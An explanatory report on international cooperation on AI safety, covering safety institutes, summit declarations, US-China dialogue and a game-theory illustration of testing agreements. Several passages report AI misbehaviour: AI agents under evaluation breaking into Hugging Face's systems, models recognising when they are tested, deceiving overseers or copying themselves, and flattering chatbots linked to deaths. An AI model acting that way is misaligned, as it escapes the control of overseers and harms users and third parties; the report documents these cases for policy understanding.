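# International government cooperation on AI: shared goals and the role of AI safety institutes

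## Why governments cooperate on AI, and what an AI safety institute is

Governments cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) by assessing its risks together, testing the strongest systems, working on common standards, telling one another about accidents and trying to spread its benefits. This cooperation took its present form in November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union attended a summit at Bletchley Park in England. AI safety institutes, which are state bodies that test and study advanced AI models, have since done much of the technical work.

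### Frontier models and the companies that build them

The cooperation centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering chemistry questions, whereas most older systems did only one. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, as well as narrower systems with harmful abilities at that level. A model is no longer at the frontier once rivals overtake it, but it keeps all its abilities, including any that worried governments.

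Developers train an AI model instead of writing out its abilities by hand. They run very large amounts of text, images or other data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") when the network makes mistakes. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, explains that abilities come out of this training and that some of them surprise the developers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Someone therefore has to test a finished model to learn what it can do.

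Building a leading system from scratch costs an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same source, which keeps the field small. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey, the United States accounts for 50 of the notable models of 2025, China for 30 and South Korea for 5. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong have one each. Companies alone made 87 of the year's 95 notable models, led by OpenAI with 19, Google with 12 and China's Alibaba with 11. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts under the United Nations (UN), counted 59 American models, 35 Chinese and 13 from everywhere else for the same year, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Stanford used a February 2026 snapshot of a database that keeps growing. Both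 counts overstate the number of frontier developers, because a model can be "notable" for its historical interest or its citations.

Computing power is even more concentrated. The UN panel estimated that 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters is located in the United States and 15% in China. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

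### Why harms and benefits cross borders

Nearly all countries use AI models that only a few countries build. More than a billion people talk to an AI system every week, according to UN panel findings reported in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). When a company in California offers a model online, a user in Nairobi can often use it the same day, along with any faults it has. Some developers also publish a model's weights, so anyone can copy and run it. Nobody can recall the model after that, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. The governments at Bletchley called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and concluded that states should address them together.

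AI agents, systems that plan and act on a computer with little human direction, could also spread harm across borders. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing models. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by experts on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, warned that a local failure of this kind could spread between countries as well as companies, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

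Most countries also lack the expertise to assess a frontier model and depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or fully adapt, according to the panel's findings as reported in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. At Bletchley, ten of the participating countries and the EU outlined how governments could divide the work of assessing models. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's record of that session, governments accept a growing role in ensuring external testing of the frontier models developed in their own countries. They also plan to share the results with other countries where the model will be available, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately", which leaves the country that holds the results considerable discretion.

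The dependence also runs the other way, though less strongly. Models perform worse in languages that are scarce in their training data, so testers in Kenya or South Korea may catch failures that testers in London or Washington would miss.

The benefits of AI cross borders as its harms do, but they spread unevenly. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. For governments of countries where few people use AI, cooperation is at least as much about access as about safety.

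### The risks and benefits that governments name

Governments and their advisers sort the risks in slightly different ways, but three classes recur.

Misuse is when a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. The participants at Bletchley were especially concerned about misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. For cybersecurity, Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same skill to repair software, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

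Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, but definitions differ on how much has to go wrong before the term applies. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues reserve it for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way back, and in February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the abilities for that. The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, uses a broader definition: people cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The breach at Hugging Face came five months after the February judgement. It ended, so it does not meet the stricter definition. But Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now come together in a real system: a goal at odds with what people wanted, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel held that stopping this incident gives no assurance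 about more capable agents, though it did not predict a severe loss of control.

Social harm covers damage to people's livelihoods, minds and institutions as AI use spreads. It includes biased decisions, manipulation, loss of trust in public information, lost jobs, and weakened judgement in people who rely on AI too much. Some of this harm has already happened. The UN panel linked chatbots that flatter users and confirm their beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. The early evidence on jobs was thinner. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment, though demand for early-career workers had begun to fall in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. The classes of risk also overlap. For example, a faked sexual image is one person's misuse of AI, but such images also become a social harm when there are many of them.

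The benefits governments cite are mostly in health, science, economic growth and public services. Radiologists use AI to detect breast cancer earlier. The standard example in science is AlphaFold, a system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and that over 3 million researchers now use. For public services, British ministers have talked of freeing teachers and police officers from routine work. Growth is the least certain of these benefits. Reuters' *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* describes a UN panel's view that productivity gains may or may not lead to broader growth. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a related point at the UN in September 2026, saying that in the first industrial revolution things got much worse for workers before they got better (quoted in ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza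 de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026).

### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests and studies advanced AI models, whatever its official name. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, is part of the Cabinet Office. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and three functions: to evaluate advanced systems, do basic research on safety, and share information between governments, companies, academics and the public.

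An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The British plan listed four areas for early evaluations. Testers would check whether a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack or seeking a weapon. They would study effects on society, such as bias and manipulation, partly from usage data after release. They would attack the safeguards to see what gets through. They would also look for abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving the people in charge or making copies of itself. These evaluations do not produce a pass or a fail, and the UK government stated from the start that the institute would not declare any system "safe". It also conceded that evaluations may miss the full extent of a model's abilities.

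An AI safety institute differs from a regulator, which can compel developers to act. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), contrasts institutes with the European Union's AI Office, which can request information from a model's developer and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act. The British institute received no such powers. techUK (2024), a trade association, described the institute's evaluations as early warning signs and noted that the developer still decides whether to release a system.

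A standards body writes down how people should build or test a product so that results from different places are comparable. It does not normally examine a company's new model before release. An AI safety institute can give it methods that have worked in practice.

An AI safety institute most resembles a company's own safety team, which usually knows the model better and has fuller access to it. In 2023, the UK government gave several reasons for a state to repeat the team's work. Companies had no common testing standard, and nobody outside could verify their results. An outside evaluator would be free of commercial pressure. Some tests require secret national security knowledge that only governments hold, a reason that would hold even if every company were fully candid. Competition law and trade secrets also limit what rival firms can tell each other, so a state body might act as a trusted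 go-between.

Real institutions do not fit these types neatly. The EU's AI Office does the work of an institute but is also a regulator. The American institute began inside a standards body, and Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) therefore describes a narrower core group, made up of the institutes set up by Britain, the United States and Japan. These are technical government bodies with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Without such powers, an institute relies on voluntary access, which means that a developer agrees to let it test a model without being legally required to.

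### How the first institutes arose and spread

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 surprised governments. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, later called it a "Sputnik moment". In April 2023 Britain announced a Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, and began hiring researchers into government. Until then, officials had mostly learned about the risks of new models from company briefings, according to *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024).

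On 26 October 2023 the British prime minister announced that the Taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to Parliament from the minister, Donelan (2023). On 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit, the United States announced its own institute, launched through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to support an executive order that President Biden had signed that week (US Department of Commerce, 2023). Britain began with a research team that would run tests, while the American institute was to develop standards for safety, security and testing, and provide environments in which researchers could try out models.

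On 2 November Britain formally launched its institute, and the eleven participants in the testing session agreed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to collaborate on tests before and after release. China had joined the Bletchley Declaration but is not listed as a participant in that session.

Other governments quickly copied the model, a spread that Mohanty and Bharadwaj call the "Bletchley effect". According to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, Japan, Canada and the EU followed within months, South Korea and Singapore presented their institutes around the Seoul summit of May 2024, and Australia, France and Kenya announced similar plans. Part of the appeal was presumably that a government can set up a technical body before deciding what the law should require of AI companies.

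At Seoul, ten countries and the EU also signed a statement of intent to link their institutes. That November, a slightly different group met in San Francisco to found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network's *Mission Statement* (2024) lists ten founding members, including Kenya, which had not signed at Seoul, but not Germany or Italy, which had. China did not join, although *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) names a Chinese AI Safety Network among the bodies that may play a similar role.

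### The main meetings, 2023 to 2027

The last entry below concerns the G20, a forum of 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union. Britain will host its 2027 summit (Cabinet Office, *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*, 2026).

- 1–2 November 2023, Bletchley Park: AI Safety Summit, source of the Bletchley Declaration.
- May 2024, Seoul: AI Seoul Summit, where governments agreed to link their institutes.
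- 21–22 November 2024, San Francisco: first meeting of the Network, on the dates in CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).
- February 2025, Paris: AI Action Summit.
- 16–20 February 2026, India: AI Impact Summit, on the dates in BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).
- 6–7 July 2026, Geneva: first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* as its scientific starting point.
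- May 2027, New York: second UN Global Dialogue.
- 27–28 November 2027, Manchester: G20 leaders' summit, under a British presidency that proposes a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, as reported in EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

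## Which goals governments can pursue together

Governments can agree that a risk is serious and still be unable to work on it together. A goal suits joint work when the states share an interest in it, pursuing it gives away little competitive advantage, and the information they exchange would do little damage in a rival's hands. Where a state could gain by cheating, the others must also be able to check whether it complies.

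The tests on advantage and information draw on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025), which describes four risks of technical safety work with a rival. The work may make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It may help the rival in particular to catch up. It may expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. And it may give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

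Rival governments have cooperated on dangerous technology before. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries would benefit from preventing an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The United States presumably had little need to check that the Soviet Union used the design, because the Soviet Union had its own reasons to lock its weapons.

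### Author's illustration: two states decide whether to test

How much checking an agreement needs depends on what a state gains by breaking it. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to test a new frontier model before release. The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A skips** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

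A state that tests alone gets 0 because it bears the delay and still faces the other state's untested model. The state that skips testing gets 2 for being first. A does better by testing if it expects B to test, since it gets 3 instead of 2, and by skipping if it expects B to skip, since it gets 1 instead of 0. A's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B to test. If A believes B will test with probability q, testing gives A 3q on average and skipping gives 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q, so A tests when q is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and talks or published test plans can be enough to get both states to test.

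If the reward for skipping alone rises from 2 to 4, perhaps because a few months' lead brings a military advantage, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. A state that skips testing gets 4 instead of 3 if the other tests, and 1 instead of 0 if the other skips too. Each state therefore skips whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by both testing. Each would gain by breaking a promise to test, even if the other were certain to keep its own.

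Inspection can restore the agreement. Suppose inspectors catch a state that skips testing with probability p, and the state then suffers a penalty F, such as lost trade. Skipping while the other state tests now yields 4 − pF on average, which is less than the 3 it would get from testing if pF exceeds 1. The penalty must therefore exceed 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 10 if they catch one in ten. It is hard to see who would impose a penalty of more than 10 on a great power.

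Real governments do not know their payoffs. A government that believes it is in a decisive race will act as if the reward were 4, even if it is actually 2.

### Safety research and the Singapore Consensus

AI safety research passes the tests most easily. A state that reads its rival's safety papers without publishing its own is free-riding, but it harms nobody, so there is little to check. American and Chinese scientists already do some of this work together. Researchers from the two countries collaborate more than those from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner for American authors of AI safety papers. Most of those American papers, however, have no foreign author.

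*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), is the broadest attempt to agree on what to study. It came out of a meeting Singapore organised on 18–19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. The listed contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, and of a think tank under China's industry ministry. None are from the American institute.

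The writers started from the International AI Safety Report and similar lists of research proposals. They sent a draft to everyone at the conference and to a steering committee of 14, at least four of them from Chinese institutions. After several rounds of comments, the final text contained the points that were broadly agreed on. This procedure favours topics that nobody objects to, and the group excluded AI policy.

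Three priorities stand out for 2026. One is to prevent misuse and help society withstand it, since prevention alone has not stopped a growing number of incidents. Another is the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues place 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. The third, which they also call for, is to develop tests and controls that still work when a model recognises that it is being tested.

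The Consensus compares AI developers with aircraft makers to explain why competitors would share such work. Boeing and Airbus compete, but they collaborate on safety information and standards because some safety advances benefit everyone and offer little competitive edge. A few well-publicised accidents can also turn people everywhere against a technology.

The comparison with aviation safety fits only part of AI research. Finding cracks in a wing does not make an aircraft faster, but some methods for making AI safer also make it more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kinds of answers they prefer. Aviation regulators can also ground a fleet, while most AI safety institutes have no such power over a model.

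### Evaluation methods and incident warnings

Evaluation methods are harder to share than most research. Governments have a common interest in sharing them, because compatible methods let one country build on another's results. But a good evaluation depends on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. A technique that does this in a test can also improve the model in use. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" greatly improved performance on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some models. A precise measure of a dangerous ability can also help a state that wants to train a model to have it. Tests of cyberattack skills may also draw on secret knowledge.

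For these reasons, Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations and shared infrastructure, such as computing clusters, harder for rivals to cooperate on than verification research or writing common protocols, though they do not advise against trying. The Singapore Consensus cites their paper when it lists "risk evaluations" among the areas of mutual interest, a more optimistic view than the paper's own. The two positions are compatible if governments treat some kinds of evaluation differently from others. Rivals could share tests for false or biased answers, along with general testing software such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, and keep their weapons tests and best elicitation techniques to themselves or their allies.

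Written protocols are less dangerous because they mostly record what all sides already know. But they are open to political misuse, as states and companies have long used standard-setting to favour their own products. Chinese organisations, for example, pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, which China could then impose on foreign companies in its market. Bucknall and colleagues regard such misuse as the exception.

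A warning about an AI incident helps both governments if the harm could spread, or if one of them might mistake a runaway AI agent for an attack. It usually embarrasses the sender somewhat but gives away little advantage, unless it reveals a vulnerability that nobody has fixed. Compliance is hard to check because a government that receives no warning cannot tell whether nothing happened or its partner kept quiet. The governments also have to agree in advance on what counts as an incident.

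### A ban on AI-made biological weapons

Biological weapons offer perhaps the clearest common interest of all, since a pathogen can come back to infect the country that released it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used them as the example of an easy first step at a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei made three proposals:

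- narrow agreements that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- systems of evaluation and verification, with which states could assess frontier models and check that others keep their commitments;
- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with a system for notifying others of incidents that matter to global security.

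States would give up very little by agreeing to the ban, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids them to develop these weapons, with or without AI. But the convention has no inspectorate, and AI makes inspection no easier, because a state could use a model in a closed laboratory without anyone outside noticing. The problem of dangerous information is also most acute when testing whether models can help make these weapons, since a good set of test questions may itself help someone make one.

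Governments could more easily check measures against misuse by private actors. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, filters that keep weapons-related text out of training data, and worldwide screening of synthetic DNA orders. An outsider could check the screening by sending a supplier a suspicious test order. However, these measures need nearly every country to take part. The Consensus warns that some developers are close to releasing open-weight models with advanced biological skills and without effective safeguards.

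Amodei's other proposals are more demanding for states, which would have to let outsiders examine their companies' models. The proposals would also bind Anthropic, although a leading developer may find common standards easier to meet than its smaller rivals do. Incident reporting had the widest support among the outside speakers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Yoshua Bengio and Clement Delangue of Hugging Face all called for some form of it. At the meeting, the American government opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

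### Human control of nuclear and other military decisions

In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China had never made this statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024).

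Neither country can look inside the other's command system, so neither can check whether the other is complying with the statement. That may not matter much. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that each side favored the restraint for its own reasons and did not make it depend on the other. The two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. In the terms of the illustration, testing was worth 3 to each government and skipping it was worth 2, and the statement made each a little more confident in the other's restraint.

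The sentence the White House published covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although Bucknall and colleagues describe the agreement as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. An AI system could still cause a war by giving a president a false warning of attack, even if a human decides whether to use the weapons.

Cooperation on human control is more difficult in conventional warfare. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike may lose to one that does not, so a side could gain a great deal by removing human approval. The American military is moving towards more autonomy. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026), an article for The Epoch Times. Governments would need to verify a promise of human control here, which would be very hard because a software change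 can make a supervised drone autonomous without any visible difference.

### Limits on capability

A limit on how capable AI may become meets the tests least well. Governments do not agree that such a limit is in their common interest. When American technology leaders called for slower development for safety, the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. President Trump said in September that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A limit would also require the leading country to give up some of its lead, while the country behind may suspect that the limit is meant to keep it behind.

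Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants talks with China to aim at agreements that constrain Chinese AI development and, to a modest extent, American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander object that this treats the talks as arms control, which requires a minimum of trust that the two countries don't yet have.

A limit would also need strong verification, whether by states themselves or by a body they set up. Inspectors might have to measure how much computing power a data centre uses, and could learn about its chips and security systems in the process. Limiting what inspectors can observe would reduce this exposure. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, lets countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Similarly, a device in a data centre might confirm one agreed figure and reveal nothing else. Such methods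 for AI are at an early stage and would have to withstand tampering by the data centre's owner.

Research on verification does much better on the tests than the limits it might one day help enforce. Verification mostly confirms what a state has already declared, so research on it is unlikely to make anyone's AI more capable, and rivals have more reason to trust a method they built together. One of them could still plant a backdoor that lets it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people who find flaws. This research would let states work out how to check a capability threshold, a level of AI ability that triggers an agreed action, before they decide whether they want one.

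### The hard case: the United States and China

The two countries with the most to agree on are also the most likely to believe that the reward for skipping is 4. Trump said in November 2026, "Whoever wins SI wins," using the administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence".

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The delegations differed because the two governments saw the talks differently. China regarded them largely as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, while Washington treated them as a matter of national security and technology governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

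Interest in cooperation revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, and wanted them to agree on the leading dangers, such as "uncontrollable agents" and non-state actors (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). American export controls were not on the AI agenda, which probably made agreement easier.

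Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September, and this time both governments put the result in writing. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side, and they nearly match. Both record a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and both record an agreement to establish a communication channel for incidents. The American text has "SI" where the Chinese text has "AI", and it puts the next exchange "by" November instead of "in" November. The White House said that the two sides had agreed on the new term. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

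The September agreement passes the tests because it obliges the two governments only to talk and restricts no models. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Trump put the American lead at a year or more and did not want to share technology: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

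The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The accounts of this meeting match less well. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on a Chinese government website, reports that Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. According to Frudd, Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

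Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview the next day, when he said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Xinhua's account does not mention military AI or a session of the dialogue that the September texts had promised for that month.

Bessent also described the military agreement in two ways, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. One version covers "any military decisions", which would include a drone's choice of target. Under the other, "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The second version would restrict the armed forces very little, since a human decision to start an operation hardly slows it down, and Bessent could fairly say that it had nothing to do with competition. The first would restrict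 both countries' forces a good deal. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Specialists disagree about what the dialogue should attempt next. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wants a crisis mechanism with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much for now. They recommend that technical experts regularly exchange methods for testing models and reducing a few narrow risks, with each side acting for its own reasons. They call this "parallel," a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their approach suits goals on which neither side gains by cheating, but it would help little with autonomous weapons or limits on capability,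 where a state may want to cheat even if it trusts its rival.

Even modest cooperation needs people to carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* argues that both governments need agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step. Without them, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process".

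## How joint declarations weigh benefits against risks

Since 2023, governments have issued five main declarations on AI, and on 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a sixth. All of them mention benefits and risks, but none quantifies either. The signatories' priorities are clearer from what they promised to do and from which governments stayed away.

| Text | Governments | Notable absences | Firmest promise |
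|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | No major AI power | Study shared risks together |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 and the EU | China | Link the AI safety institutes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 to 61 | United States, Britain | Start projects on public-interest AI, energy and jobs |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Dozens, including the United States and China | No major AI power | Voluntary initiatives |
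| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 or 9 | United States, China | Common framework for evaluations; shutdown mechanisms at companies |
| Manchester Compact | None yet | – | Four proposed guardrails |

The Paris Call is the most demanding of the declarations and has the support of the fewest governments, though it is less than a month old and still open to new endorsements.

### Bletchley and Seoul

The UK government's official text of the Bletchley Declaration begins with the "enormous global opportunities" of AI, then lists uses in public services, food security, science and clean energy. It weighs these against the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a phrase Chambers quoted in a report on the summit for Technology Record. The signatories agreed that countries should consider regulation that favours innovation and is proportionate to the risk. That wording is broad enough that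 governments could accept it whether they had strict rules or none.

Under the declaration, developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but the governments only encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous abilities. Nobody promised to delay or withhold a model, which probably made it easier for the UK government (2023) to bring the United States and China into the same agreement.

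Six months later, in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders placed innovation and inclusion beside safety and called for narrowing the digital divides between and within countries. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a second statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). techUK's *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit* reports that they agreed to spend the following months developing proposals for assessing AI risks. The leaders presented safety, innovation and inclusion as supporting one another, so they did not have to decide which takes priority when they conflict, for instance when a safety test delays a useful product.

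### Paris 2025: two refusals for different reasons

France and India, which co-chaired the AI Action Summit in February 2025, moved the emphasis from dangerous models to who gains from AI. The closing text, published in Canada by the Prime Minister's Office as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists six priorities, including wider access, better jobs, less market concentration and sustainable AI. Only one of the six mentions safety, with "safe" as one of seven adjectives. The statement later credits the Bletchley and Seoul summits and argues that economies will benefit only if trust and safety advance.

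Most of the commitments made in Paris were to start new projects. Founding members launched a platform for public-interest AI to support shared data, models and computing power. The participants also welcomed an observatory with the International Energy Agency on AI's energy use, and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

Reports differ on how many countries signed. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) gives 58. RTP's *Mais de 60 países sem EUA e Reino Unido pedem IA ética*, a Portuguese report based on the news agency AFP, gives more than 60 and mentions a list of the "first 61 signatories". That list may include organisations as well as countries, since The Brussels Times also names the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. If so, 58 is the better count of countries.

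The United States and Britain both declined to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and urged Europeans to look at AI "with optimism, rather than trepidation". His main worry was losing AI's benefits, whereas Britain complained that the text did too little about risk. According to The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, Downing Street thought the text offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and too little on the "harder questions" of national security. Downing Street denied that the American refusal had influenced it. It would have had reason to deny this either way, but its objections do differ from Vance's.

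President Macron, the host, wanted both rules and growth. At the summit, he spoke of a "framework of trust" for AI and announced €109 billion of private investment in France.

### New Delhi 2026: benefits for whom?

At the Paris summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, warned against leaving the global South behind. A year later India hosted the next summit, which it called the AI Impact Summit. The New Delhi declaration is voluntary and gives most weight to spreading AI's benefits. The United States, which had not signed the Paris statement, endorsed it, as did China.

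Amitabh Kant, formerly India's chief G20 negotiator, put the Indian case bluntly at a side event, arguing that AI is not "fit for purpose" if women, farmers and students across the world do not use it (LatestLY, 2026). On this view, low use is itself a failure, and a safety rule that keeps AI from a farmer does harm that should count against the rule. Eileen Donahoe, a former American envoy for digital freedom, answered at the same event that people will not adopt a technology they do not trust. Kant and Donahoe can both be right. A farmer who gets bad advice from a chatbot may stop using it, but a month's delay for testing in California helps that farmer only if the testers check for bad farming advice.

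Some participants thought the emphasis on use had pushed out everything else. Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of the group that ran the event, complained that the word "safety" was missing from the summit's title and feared that safety was missing from its agenda too.

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, told the UN in September 2026 that AI could drive new prosperity but would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Lee was concerned with how the gains from AI are divided, whereas Kant was concerned with how many people use it. Wide use doesn't guarantee that the gains are shared, since everyone might use a chatbot every day while most of the profit goes to a few companies abroad.

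### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting resulted in the Paris Call, which the Élysée published as *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The English title has "safety and security" where the French has only "sécurité", which covers both.

The Call opens by describing AI as an unprecedented driver of "economic, scientific, and social progress", but it names no disease or industry that would benefit. It is much more specific about risk. The evaluations are to focus on misuse, including in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on dangers from growing autonomy, including loss of control.

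The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the signatories' three sets of commitments in full. They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and collect them in a public repository. They will divide responsibility among governments, researchers and companies according to their roles. They will also share warnings of serious incidents, but they promised only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

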